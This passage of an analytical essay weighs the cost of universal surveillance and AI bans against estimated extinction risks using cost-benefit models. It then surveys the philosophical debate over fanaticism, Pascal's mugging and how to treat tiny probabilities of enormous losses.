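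Jones then ran ten million simulations in which he varied the size of the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of a life. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. In the main example, it also falls to zero if the initial risk is lowered from 1% to 0.1%. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he could not say exactly what the right number was.

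In about two-thirds of Jones's simulations, it was worth spending at least 1% of GDP to reduce the risk. Bostrom's Panopticon would cost roughly that much, but this doesn't show that it would be worth building. Jones assumes that the spending reduces the risk, so surveillance would have to reduce it at least as well as the same money spent on safety research. He also counts only lost consumption as a cost and leaves out lost liberty.

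### When preventing AI has a cost of its own

Surveillance could also enforce a ban on advanced AI, but people would then lose the benefits of AI as well as their privacy. An earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), estimates how much risk those benefits would justify. Suppose AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being, it is best to use AI for 40 years. Over that time, people would become 55 times richer if they survived, but they would face a one-in-three chance of extinction.

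Few people would take that gamble, and the result changes drastically if extra consumption loses its value faster. Economists measure how fast it does so with a coefficient of risk aversion, which is 1 in the example above. If the coefficient is 2, people should stop using AI after four and a half years, at a total extinction risk of about 4%. If AI brings a 2% chance of extinction each year instead of 1%, they should not use it at all, whether the coefficient is 1 or 2.

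AI might also cure diseases. In a second model, Jones treats extinction as a one-time risk and calculates the largest risk worth taking. With a coefficient of 2, it is 4.9% if AI only speeds up growth, and 29% if AI also halves the death rate, which raises the average lifespan from 100 to 200 years. Jones told SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, that this jump was the surprise. The acceptable risk rises so much because each extra dollar matters less to someone who is already rich, while extra years of life keep their value.

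Under the second model, a ban is therefore worthwhile at a 10% risk of extinction if AI would only make people richer. If AI would also double their lifespans, a ban would do more harm than good, even before counting the loss of liberty from enforcing it.

These limits probably allow too much risk from AI. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* allows for economic growth without advanced AI, which weakens the case for taking large risks. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, though he acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse.

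### The break-even price of universal tags

Bostrom supposes that tags would cost $140 per person a year, and he claimed that the total would be less than 1% of world GDP. In 2019, when he published the paper, covering 7.7 billion people would have cost about $1.08 trillion. That was 1.2% of world output at market exchange rates (roughly $88 trillion) and 0.8% at purchasing power parity (around $135 trillion), which allows for lower prices in poorer countries. His claim therefore held only at purchasing power parity. By 2026 world output had grown to roughly $120 trillion at market rates, and tags for 8.2 billion people, at about $1.15 trillion a year, would cost just under 1% of that.

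Whether the tags are worth the money depends on how their annual cost compares with their annual benefit. Posner (2006) argues in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* that most coastal towns should not move inland to avoid tsunamis, because the annual cost of protection must be compared with the annual expected damage, not the total. Similarly, the cost of one year of surveillance cannot be compared with the whole of a 10% risk of extinction over ten years.

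Assume that a life is worth $1 million, about a tenth of the American figure, because most people are poorer than Americans and could pay less for safety. The tags break even if they lower the risk of extinction each year by

> $140 ÷ $1,000,000 = 0.014%

or 0.014 percentage points. The size of the population makes no difference, because the cost and the number of lives at stake grow together. Each person would be paying $140 a year to reduce their own chance of dying in an extinction by about 1 in 7,000.

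The calculation so far puts no price on liberty. Suppose each person would accept being watched only if paid a certain sum every year. Adding that sum to the $140 gives the results below. The last column uses a value of $10 million per life instead.

| Yearly sum each person would need | Total cost per person | Break-even cut in annual risk, $1 million per life | Break-even cut in annual risk, $10 million per life |
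|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $140 | 0.014 points | 0.0014 points |
| $1,000 | $1,140 | 0.11 points | 0.011 points |
| $10,000 | $10,140 | 1.0 points | 0.10 points |

Surveillance looks better in the last column, but anyone who values lives at American prices should value privacy at American prices too. People with ten times as much money would probably ask for more than $1,000 to give up their privacy.

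Evan Hubinger's estimate of at least a 10% risk within ten years corresponds to about 1.05% a year. If a life is worth $1 million and liberty is worth nothing, the tags would have to remove just over 1% of that risk to be worth their cost. If each person would need $1,000 a year to compensate for lost liberty, the figure rises to 11%, and at $10,000 it rises to 97%. For someone who shares Hubinger's estimate, the result therefore depends on the price put on liberty. The cost of the equipment hardly matters, especially if Bostrom is right that the system could pay for itself by reducing crime.

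The tags are much harder to justify at lower estimates of the risk. The AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave a median probability of 3% for extinction by AI by 2100, or about 0.04% a year. At that level, the tags could break even if the loss of liberty counted for nothing, but not if each person needed $1,000 in compensation for it, even if the tags removed the entire risk. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, or about 0.005% a year, which is too low to justify even the tags' $140 cost. These comparisons cover only extinction by AI, and tags that also prevented engineered pandemics would be worth more. The comparisons don't establish whether the tags would prevent either.

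### Can liberty have a price?

Richard Posner, an American appeals judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, thought that governments could weigh liberty against catastrophe much as they weigh anything else. His book *Catastrophe* (2004) examines asteroids, particle accelerator accidents, climate change and bioterrorism. According to *The Big One* (Parson 2007), Posner argues that cost-benefit analysis is useful for such dangers even if the probabilities are little better than informed speculation.

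Mises Daily, a libertarian publication hostile to Posner's book, quotes his view that civil liberties are "the point of balance between security and liberty, with neither entitled to priority". It also reports his suggestion that people might have to learn to live with surveillance like that in George Orwell's *1984*. In a chapter called *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*, Posner suggests that lawyers may be making catastrophe more likely by exaggerating how much vigorous measures against terrorism would restrict civil liberties.

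Posner's own numbers would not easily justify Bostrom's tags. According to Mises Daily, he put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, which is less than $100,000 for each of the roughly 6.4 billion people then alive. At that value, the tags would need to cut the annual risk by 0.15 percentage points even if nobody minded wearing them. If each person needed $1,000 in compensation for wearing one, the tags would need to cut it by 1.2 points, which is more than Hubinger's estimate of the entire annual risk. To support universal surveillance while valuing human life so low, Posner would have to think that the danger was enormous or that people lose very little when the state watches them.

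Parson agrees with Posner that these risks deserve more attention, but thinks his method is underdeveloped and that he applies it inconsistently. The method can settle little when the probabilities are as uncertain as they are for particle accelerators. Before a collider opened in 2000 at the American laboratory Brookhaven, a team there tried to put an upper limit on the chance that it would destroy the Earth. The limit was 1 in 500,000 a year, but other assumptions gave 1 in 50,000 or 1 in 500 billion. For today's population, the highest of these corresponds to 166,000 expected deaths a year and the lowest to one every 60 years, so a regulator could justify either closing the collider or ignoring the danger.

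Posner did not always apply the method himself. In an online discussion in 2005, someone who thought he was more likely to be killed by a car than by a terrorist attack asked whether the government should therefore ban cars. Healy (2005), in *Posner forgets himself again*, accuses Posner of abandoning the approach that made him famous by deciding that radical uncertainty rules out calculating with probabilities. If Healy is right, Posner could not also claim that a calculation favoured security over liberty.

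Posner went further in a later book on the Constitution and terrorism. A reviewer for The New York Review of Books observed that he almost always found that the threat of a catastrophic attack outweighed individual rights. A writer on TeachPrivacy, a privacy law blog, objects that Posner caricatures his opponents as absolutists. The writer argues that most civil libertarians also weigh costs and benefits, but think particular programmes provide too little security to justify what people lose. On this view, the two sides disagree about how large the costs and benefits are, so measuring them should help.

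Researchers could estimate the monetary value of liberty as they estimate the value of a life, from what people do or say. Many people let phone apps track them in return for a free map or game, which suggests that they place a low value on privacy. But they can delete the app or leave the phone at home, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how much they would want to be paid to wear a camera that they could not legally take off.

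Asking people directly has problems too. Someone with $500 to spare cannot pay more than $500 to avoid surveillance, but might refuse to accept it for less than $50,000. Asking what people would accept seems fairer if they are entitled to their privacy to begin with. A few extreme answers can also dominate the average. If 99% of people would wear the tag for nothing and the other 1% would want $1 million a year, the average is $10,000 a year, and on Hubinger's estimate the tags would have to remove almost all of the risk to justify that cost. If even one person would refuse at any price, the average has no limit. An analyst could cap such answers or leave them out, but either choice might determine the result.

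A deeper problem with adding up individual prices is that one person's privacy matters to other people. Bostrom acknowledges that universal surveillance could help an intolerant majority impose its views and could remove the anonymity that protects people with unusual ways of life. Someone who would happily wear a tag for $100 may still depend on journalists and opposition politicians who could not work while wearing one. Similarly, many citizens might sell their vote for $50, but it would be absurd to value an election at $50 per voter.

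It also matters who decides how much value to place on liberty. Eric Posner (Richard Posner's son) and Adrian Vermeule argue in *Terror in the Balance* (2007) that in an emergency the government should be free to use any legal instrument that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports, without judges second-guessing it. But a government that wants new powers has an incentive to set the value of liberty low. Making officials publish the value they used and the reduction in risk they expect would at least let the public dispute both. People who think privacy is a right that shouldn't be traded for other benefits will still object to the whole procedure.

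### What if the expected loss has no limit?

All these calculations put a finite price on extinction. At $1 million per life, the deaths of 8.2 billion people would cost $8.2 quadrillion. In a 2009 paper on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman showed that cost-benefit analysis can break down without such a limit, a result he called the dismal theorem.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of losing $1 trillion, and the probability halves each time the loss doubles, giving a 5% chance of losing $2 trillion, a 2.5% chance of losing $4 trillion, and so on. Each possibility adds $100 billion to the expected loss, so the total grows without limit. If the probability instead fell by three-quarters with each doubling, the possibilities would add $100 billion, $50 billion, $25 billion and so on, and the total would never exceed $200 billion.

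The first pattern is a fat tail, in which the probability of a loss falls too slowly, as the loss grows, for extreme losses to be ignored. Weitzman argued that forecasts of climate change have fat tails because scientists must infer from limited data how bad the outcomes could be. He also assumed that the harm to people grows without limit as their consumption approaches zero. Together, these conditions imply that society should be willing to give up almost everything for a little more safety. Weitzman did not recommend doing that, but concluded that the answer depends heavily on where the analyst caps the loss, which is largely a matter of judgment.

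The climate economist William Nordhaus replied that Weitzman's theorem holds only under special conditions, where the tail of the probability distribution is fat enough and people regard the worst outcomes as almost infinitely bad. Their behaviour suggests otherwise, since they accept tiny risks of death for small conveniences, and societies do not spend everything they have on stopping asteroids. Governments can also learn and change course before the worst happens. Nordhaus agreed that Weitzman's point about the choice of probability distributions was important.

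If only people now alive count and each life has a finite value, Nordhaus is right that the expected loss cannot be infinite. Weitzman's warning still applies in a milder form, because a tenfold change in the value of a life changes the break-even point tenfold. The theorem also doesn't favour surveillance in particular. If a permanent tyranny could also do unlimited harm, there would be an infinite expected loss on both sides, and subtracting one from the other would give no answer.

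Another option is to stop calculating expected losses and concentrate on the worst case. Under a rule called maximin, a government chooses the policy whose worst outcome is the least bad. Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who recommends breakeven analysis, argued in a 2020 article that this is usually a terrible rule for regulators. He thought it could make sense in four situations:

- The worst case is very bad and reasonably likely.
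- The worst case is very unlikely but so bad that preventing it is still worthwhile in expected value.
- The probabilities have fat tails.
- Nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes at all.

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would already justify prevention in the first two situations. In the other two, Sunstein warns that the rule becomes hard to defend if prevention is very expensive or means giving up very large benefits. Extinction by AI may well fall under the last situation, but universal surveillance is very expensive, so his warning applies to it.

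Maximin also supports surveillance less than it first appears to. The rule compares only the worst possible outcomes and ignores their probabilities, so it doesn't favour a measure for lowering the risk of extinction from 10% to 9.9%, or even to 1%. Surveillance would have to make extinction impossible before the rule could favour it, and a government would then have to compare extinction with the worst outcome that surveillance itself could lead to.

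## Should a tiny probability of an enormous loss decide what we do?

If future people count, then no matter how small the probability of extinction is, we can imagine a future so large that the expected loss outweighs everything else. Long before anyone worried about AI, philosophers were arguing about whether such calculations should determine what we do.

Most discussions of fanaticism concern tiny chances of enormous gains. Surveillance is supposed to prevent an enormous loss, so the relevant version is what Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, calls negative fanaticism. On this view, for any certain loss and any probability above zero, there is some larger loss so bad that we should accept the certain loss to avoid that probability of the larger one. If the certain loss is everybody's privacy, this is the simplest form of the argument for surveillance. Russell thinks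 it is natural, though not logically required, for anyone who accepts fanaticism about gains to accept it about losses too.

### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that someone unsure whether God exists should live as a believer. If God exists, the believer gains eternity in heaven, and if not, the believer gives up only some worldly pleasures. An infinite reward multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so it makes no difference how unlikely God is. The usual objection is that there might be other gods, including some who punish people for believing in Pascal's. Belief and disbelief could then each lead to infinite rewards or punishments, and multiplying them by their probabilities no longer shows which choice is better.

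The problem arises even when the stakes are finite. In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky described such a case in a post called *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if you refuse. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3^^3 is already about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with 7.6 trillion threes in it, and 3^^^^3 is far larger still.

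Yudkowsky worried that threats may not become less believable fast enough to offset their size as they grow. Standard ways of formalising Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, make a hypothesis less probable the longer its description is. This number is enormous, but it takes only a few symbols to write.

Bostrom (2009) turned the threat into an offer in *Pascal's mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet. The ten livres in it are worth one happy day to Pascal, and in return the mugger promises to use magic to give him extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks the chance that the mugger can and will do this is one in ten quadrillion, so the mugger offers a thousand quadrillion days. Pascal would then give up one day for an expected 100. He can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

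The change from a threat to an offer matters because, as *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* points out, a person could defeat the threat by resolving never to give in to blackmail, but this resolution doesn't help against a generous offer. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, replies that Pascal's confidence should fall as the promised reward rises. It does fall early in Bostrom's story, where Pascal gives the mugger a 1 in 1,000 chance of repaying 100 livres but a much lower chance of repaying 20,000.

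This reply works only if the probability falls at least as fast as the reward grows. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, Robin Hanson suggested why it might. Very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of a vast number of others, so a stranger who claims to be one of them is correspondingly unlikely to be right. This works well against a stranger who claims magical powers, since nothing they say could overcome odds of one in 3^^^^3. It is much less useful against ordinary dangers, because the odds against any particular person deciding the fate of eight billion others are only billions to one, and good scientific evidence can overcome that.

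The mugger doesn't need to appeal to magic either. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub persuades one of Pascal's descendants to buy him a pint by citing plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect it.

### Bostrom's sum

Bostrom himself had made a serious argument from the size of the future. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he supposes that Earth can support a billion people for another billion years. If each person lives for a century, that makes 10¹⁶ lives, even if nobody ever leaves the planet. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or one in a hundred million, is then worth

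> 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸

or 100 million lives. If only people alive today counted, it would be worth about 80.

Bostrom also considers a future in which far more people live as computer simulations. He calculates that even if his estimate of their number has only a 1% chance of being right, lowering the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth as much as 10²⁰ lives. That reduction is one in 10²⁰, so anyone who made a large sacrifice for it would almost certainly get nothing in return.

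In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that such sums inflate the value of reducing risk. One error he discusses concerns cumulative risk. The 10¹⁶ people will exist only if humanity survives for ten million centuries, and preventing extinction in this century does not prevent it in later ones. If every century carries a 1% risk of extinction, humanity can expect to last about 100 more centuries, or about 10¹¹ lives. Bostrom's reduction is then worth 1,000 lives instead of 100 million.

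The larger figure requires assuming that the risk will soon fall almost to zero and stay there. An advocate of surveillance might reply that permanent surveillance would keep it there. But then the argument depends on the surveillance never ending, which is what its opponents fear.

### The devil's tickets

Expected value theory leads to fanaticism if there is no limit to how good or bad things can be. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that every alternative to the theory has implausible consequences of its own.

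They imagine that you are on your deathbed, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for one that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999. You accept, and he offers you 100 years with a probability of 0.999². Each exchange multiplies the prize by ten and its probability by 0.999. You keep accepting, and within an hour you have made 50,000 exchanges.

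| Exchanges made | Years of happy life on the ticket | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 50% |
| 6,904 | 10⁶⁹⁰⁴ | 0.1% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | About 2 in 10²² |

You die that night. Every exchange looked like a bargain, yet it seems mad to have made all of them. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory for ranking such gambles must have one of three properties:

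- **Recklessness:** you should give up any certain good, however large, for a tiny enough chance of something sufficiently better. This is nearly the same as fanaticism.
- **Timidity:** at some point you may refuse an exchange because it slightly lowers your chance of winning, no matter how much larger the new prize is.
- **Non-transitivity:** each ticket can be better than the one before without the last being better than the first.

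The usual objection to non-transitive preferences is that they make people easy to exploit. Suppose you prefer each ticket to the one before it, but prefer the first to the last. You would pay a small fee for each exchange, including the one that gets your first ticket back, and end up with the same ticket and less money. Beckstead and Thomas don't favour giving up transitivity, though they accept that their paradox makes doing so somewhat more attractive.

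Recklessness leads to trouble in the St Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is 2 units of value if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total has no limit, and a reckless person should prefer the game to any finite prize. If they played and won a billion units, they should want to give the billion back for another game, and the same would be true whatever they had won. The game is therefore better than every one of its possible results, which hardly makes sense.

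Reckless people also become obsessed with infinity, because they prefer even a minute chance of an infinite reward to any finite reward. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants of ours who are almost certain that infinite value is impossible. These descendants could use their resources to create a utopia or to keep looking for infinite value. If they were reckless, they would probably spend nearly everything on the search, and continue even as their estimate of the chance of success fell towards zero.

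Timidity can be just as strange. Suppose ten billion years of happy life is already so good that further years add almost nothing, and you can choose between two coin tosses. On the first, heads gives you ten billion happy years and tails gives you an hour of misery. On the second, heads gives you 10⁸⁰ happy years and tails gives you an hour and one second of misery. A timid theory of this kind implies that you should choose the first toss, to avoid a 50% chance of one more second of misery.

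Beckstead and Thomas think timidity about losses is even harder to defend, because it implies a limit to how bad things can get. A limit on the value of extra happy years has some appeal, since a person might eventually tire of life, but extra years of suffering do not seem to matter less and less. Someone who fears a catastrophe full of suffering therefore has a harder time escaping fanaticism than someone who hopes for a utopia.

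Even people who prefer timidity may end up acting recklessly if they are unsure that timidity is right. Suppose you are 99% sure that value has a limit and 1% sure that it has none. A popular way to handle moral uncertainty is to average the theories, weighting each by your confidence in it. When the stakes are high enough, the theory without a limit determines the result, so you act recklessly despite believing that recklessness is almost certainly wrong. You could avoid this by following only the theory you find most plausible, but then you would ignore the others even when, according to them, a great deal is at stake.

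### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson is one of the few philosophers who openly defend fanaticism (*In defense of fanaticism*, 2022). He imagines a donor who could spend $2,000 on bed nets that would certainly save one person from malaria, or on research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of one day making infinitely many happy lives possible. Wilkinson admits that his intuition favours the nets, but he thinks the research is the better choice.

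He gives little weight to such intuitions because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were just as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in 1,000,000. In another, people would not pay anything to insure themselves against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. People are presumably just as bad at imagining 10¹⁶ lives. These results are a fair reason to be wary of the intuitions, but they don't show that multiplying the probability by the size of the loss is right.

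Wilkinson's main argument is that if we reject fanaticism, our choices depend on irrelevant facts. Suppose the total value of the world's history has an upper limit. How much it matters to save a million people today then depends on how close history has already come to that limit, and therefore on how well people lived in ancient Egypt. It is absurd for a government to need to study ancient Egypt before deciding whether to prevent a disaster.

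Some ways of rejecting fanaticism avoid this problem, because they rank options the same way however well the ancient Egyptians lived. Wilkinson replies that even uncertainty about how well they lived creates a problem for these views. His argument relies on a principle that nearly all decision theorists accept, which is that we should prefer an option that stochastically dominates the alternative. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level.

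Suppose a safe option saves 1,000 lives for certain, and a risky one has a one-in-a-billion chance of saving an astronomical number. Taken alone, neither option dominates the other. But the total value also includes everything else in history, and nobody knows how much that is worth. For any target total, the safe option makes the difference only if the rest of history falls short by 1,000 lives or fewer. If our uncertainty about history is very wide, the chance of that might be one in a trillion. The risky option makes the difference if the gamble pays off and the rest of history falls short by almost any amount. If history has an even chance of falling short, the probability of both is one in two billion, 500 times higher.

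The risky option dominates if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every target. This can happen if the prize is large enough and our uncertainty about history has fat enough tails. Someone who rejects fanaticism would then have to take the gamble while unsure about ancient Egypt, but might refuse it after learning the facts.

Wilkinson makes this look worse by moving the example to the ancient Indus Valley, about which archaeologists know less. Suppose years of digging could establish exactly how well people lived there. An opponent of fanaticism can know in advance that the gamble will turn out to be no better than the safe option, whatever the archaeologists find, yet has to prefer the gamble until they finish digging. Wilkinson considers this deeply irrational, and worse than fanaticism.

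### Russell's reply

Russell answers that fanatics violate the same principles. The complaint about ancient Egypt, a version of which Beckstead and Thomas also make, relies on what he calls separability, the principle that anything our choice cannot affect should make no difference to which option is better. Russell shows that separability contradicts stochastic dominance when prizes grow without limit.

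His proof uses a gamble, W, that works like the St Petersburg game and creates 2, 4, 8 or more happy lives. Two other gambles, X and Y, have the same odds, but each prize is one life smaller, so they create 1, 3, 7 or more. W is clearly better than either X or Y. Separability then implies that running W both here and in a distant galaxy is better than running X here and Y there.

However, Russell makes X and Y depend on the tosses in W and on one extra coin. If the extra coin lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates one fewer than twice as many lives as W. If it lands tails, X and Y swap outcomes. Either way, X and Y together create exactly as many lives as two copies of W. Two copies of W would therefore have to be better than themselves.

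The Indus Valley argument relies on a different principle, that you should prefer an option now if you know you would prefer it whatever you learned. Fanatics violate this principle too. Suppose a fanatic has played the St Petersburg game but does not yet know the result. Whatever the result is, the fanatic would prefer a new game after learning it, but until then the old game and the new one are equally good.

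Russell finds that weaker versions of both principles still support fanaticism. He does not claim to know whether fanaticism is true, and concludes that all the consistent views are very strange. His reply greatly weakens Wilkinson's comparison, because defenders of fanaticism now have absurd commitments too. Someone who finds it obvious that Pascal should keep his wallet can reasonably go on thinking so.

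### Can we ignore small probabilities?

The most direct way to avoid fanaticism is probability discounting. In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed treating very small probabilities as zero, and Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have recently defended versions of it. They disagree with earlier writers about what counts as very small. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon set the threshold at 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. Monton suggests about one in two quadrillion, which is 200 billion times lower.

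Smith argues that no real person can work with precise probabilities, so any usable rule has to allow a small margin of error. He concludes that since we may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, we may also ignore those with a probability very close to it. Wilkinson objects that the rule permitting this would need its own margin of error, and so would the next one, until we could ignore everything. Smith's preferred version also lets the threshold for ignoring an outcome vary between gambles. When a gamble has finitely many outcomes, he sets the threshold below the probability of the least likely one, so he does not rule out fanaticism.

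Monton argues from the fact that we live only once. Choosing the highest expected value usually works well for someone who makes the same bet many times, but nobody lives long enough to expect to win a one-in-a-quadrillion bet. Wilkinson accepts that this argument has some force when people choose for themselves, but he thinks it is weaker for moral choices, because so many people make them that even long shots sometimes succeed. However, humanity could not try again after going extinct.

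The most practical objection to ignoring small probabilities is that they add up. Suppose a government ignores anything less likely than one in a million, and the risk of extinction over the next 55 years is 1%. Fifty-five years is about 20,000 days, so if the risk is spread evenly, the chance of extinction on any one day is about one in two million. A government that considers each day separately will ignore the risk every day, and so ignore the whole 1%. It could make the same mistake by dividing the risk among thousands of laboratories or possible attackers.

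Because of this partition problem, a rule that ignores small probabilities can ignore even a near-certain disaster. Dividing a 99% chance of death into two million equally likely ways of dying gives each a probability of about one in two million. In a 2016 reply to Smith, Yoaav Isaacs argued that anyone who neglects small probabilities must either accept arbitrarily high risks for arbitrarily small rewards or violate dominance, the principle that we should not choose an option that is sure to turn out worse.

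Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, which they call tail discounting. You ignore an outcome only if the total chance of things turning out at least that badly, rather than the chance of that outcome alone, is below the threshold. All the ways humanity could go extinct then count together, so the 1% risk is not ignored. But the cutoff is still sharp. If the threshold is one in a million, a chance just below the threshold of saving 10⁸⁰ lives is no better than a chance just above it of saving one life.

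Petra Kosonen has pointed out that people who ignore small probabilities can also be exploited. Suppose your threshold is again one in a million. Option A has a 1 in 600,000 chance of saving a billion lives, and option B saves one life for certain. You prefer A, which saves about 1,667 lives in expectation. Now suppose you get your chosen option only if a coin lands heads. Before the toss, A has a 1 in 1.2 million chance of success, so you ignore it and prefer B. You would therefore pay to switch from A to B before the toss, and if the coin landed heads, you would pay again to switch back.

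You could avoid this by sticking to a plan made at the start, but if the coin landed heads, you would have to choose B over A even though A was better by your own standards. Kosonen has also argued that discounting tiny probabilities doesn't eliminate concern for the far future. If the overall chance of extinction is above the threshold, people who ignore tiny probabilities still have to take it into account, at least when they consider everyone's efforts to prevent it together.

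### Limits on value and aversion to risk

Another approach keeps all the probabilities but puts an upper limit on utility. Suppose nothing can matter more than a trillion lives. A mugger with a one-in-ten-quadrillion chance of keeping his promises can then offer at most 0.0001 expected lives, however many he promises. Unlike recklessness, this form of timidity avoids the paradoxes of the St Petersburg game.

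Putting a limit on value has the other problems of timidity, including that what we should do can depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt. It can also still favor long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians believe that life has always been good, although they can't rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. If the historians are right, the world is already close to the limit, and improving everyone's life adds almost nothing. It might therefore be better to help a few people only if the conspiracy theory is true than to help everyone only if the historians are right.

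The result also depends heavily on where one sets the limit, as it does with the cap on losses in Weitzman's argument. With a limit of a trillion lives, Bostrom's one-in-a-hundred-million reduction in risk is worth at most 10,000 lives, compared with 100 million in his own calculation.

Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory allows for caution, which expected value theory perhaps wrongly leaves out, but it does not rule out fanaticism. It lets people give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble, for example by squaring the probability of doing better than the worst outcome. A one-in-a-million chance of a prize then counts as one in a trillion, but the mugger can make up for this by multiplying the prize by a million.

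Squaring has the opposite effect for a danger. If a loss has a one-in-a-million chance, the chance of avoiding it is 0.999999. Squaring that gives about 0.999998, so the loss counts as though its probability were two in a million. A 10% chance of a catastrophe would count as 19%. Cautious people of this kind should be willing to pay up to twice as much for prevention, a fairly modest change.

Caution may not favour survival, though. Richard Pettigrew has found that risk aversion of this kind may count against preserving humanity, because a long future could go very badly. Suppose that if humanity survives, there is a 70% chance of a future worth +100 and a 30% chance of one worth −100, and that extinction counts as 0. The ordinary expected value of survival is

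> 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40

so survival is much better. Squaring the chance of the good future gives

> −100 + 0.7² × 200 = −2

and extinction comes out slightly ahead. If the chance of a good future were 75% instead, survival would win again with 12.5. The result is therefore sensitive to how likely bad futures are. A permanent tyranny is one of the futures that a cautious person would most want to avoid, so risk aversion does not clearly favour surveillance either.

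### Stochastic dominance as the only rule

Christian Tarsney developed the argument about background uncertainty into a separate theory. He requires only that people never choose a stochastically dominated option, not that they maximise expected value. In simple cases, this rule lets a person either accept or refuse a one-in-a-billion gamble, because neither choice dominates the other. But people who care about the total value of the universe are always very uncertain about the parts their choice doesn't affect. When that uncertainty is included, the option with the higher expected value often dominates.

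According to Wilkinson, Tarsney argues that background uncertainty requires us to follow the expected value in a wide range of gambles with probabilities of at least one in a billion, and probably in some that are much less likely. When the probability is low enough, the background uncertainty is no longer wide enough to require this, and people may follow the expected value or ignore it. The theory explains why we should take a one-in-a-million risk seriously but may still refuse Pascal's mugger. Unlike discounting, it doesn't require choosing a threshold.

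The argument requires the right kind of uncertainty about how much value exists outside Earth. If we knew there was none, many of these requirements would disappear, and it is odd for a government's duty to prevent a catastrophe to depend on whether there is life in other galaxies. The argument would also not persuade someone who cares only about the difference their own choice makes, and not about the total amount of value.

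In a later paper, *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney criticizes the view that we must always refuse fanatical gambles. He argues that fully satisfying the intuition behind this view conflicts with three very plausible principles: preferences should not run in circles, a minimal form of dominance should hold, and it should always be possible to make any outcome better or worse. The third principle rules out any outcome so bad that nothing could be worse. Someone worried about catastrophes would be uncomfortable giving it up, because they usually think that two ruined planets are worse than one.

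### Karnofsky's different diagnosis

All these theories take the probabilities and stakes as given. In a 2011 post, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that people often go wrong earlier, by taking a rough estimate literally. A huge estimate based on thin evidence is probably wrong, so we should shrink it towards a prior, meaning what we would have expected before seeing the estimate.

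The size of the adjustment depends on how reliable the estimate is. Suppose measures of some kind usually do about zero good, with a standard deviation of 1 unit, and their effects follow a bell curve. If someone estimates that a new measure does X units of good, and the estimate has a standard error of s, the best guess is

> X ÷ (1 + s²)

If a careful study finds that a measure does 2 units of good, with an error of 0.5, our best guess is 1.6 units. If someone claims that a measure does 1,000 units of good, but the error is as large as the claim, our best guess is about 0.001. If they raise the claim to a million with no better evidence, the error grows to match and our best guess drops to 0.000001. On these assumptions, a mugger's offer becomes less attractive as he promises more.

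The adjustment depends on the bell curve, which makes extreme effects almost impossible before any evidence is considered. If the prior has fat tails, as Weitzman thought forecasts of climate damage do, the adjustment reduces large estimates much less. A few measures, such as the eradication of smallpox, have done thousands of times more good than a typical one, so a bell curve may understate the chance of extreme effects.

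Karnofsky's method also doesn't resolve the devil's offer, because the odds on the devil's tickets are known. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), a friend gives Pascal similar advice, to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities. But someone certain of the odds and the prizes would still have to choose between recklessness and timidity.

Governments don't know the odds, so Karnofsky's warning is more useful to officials than any of the trilemma's three options. If they have only a speculative argument that universal surveillance would cut the risk of extinction by five percentage points, they should shrink that figure towards what earlier surveillance programmes achieved, and treat estimates of the harm in the same way. How much they should shrink p(doom) itself depends on how thin the evidence for it is.

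### How small is too small?

The table shows how much weight the main theories would give to lowering the risk of a catastrophe by three different amounts.

| Theory | 1% | One in a million | One in 10²⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value with no limit | Full weight | Full weight | Full weight, so it can outweigh everything else |
| Discounting below 1 in 10,000 | Full weight | None | None |
| Discounting below one in two quadrillion | Full weight | Full weight | None |
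| Utility limited to a trillion lives | At most 10 billion lives | At most 1 million lives | Almost none |
| Risk-weighted theory with squaring | About double | About double | About double |
| Stochastic dominance with wide uncertainty | Usually required | Usually required | Usually optional |

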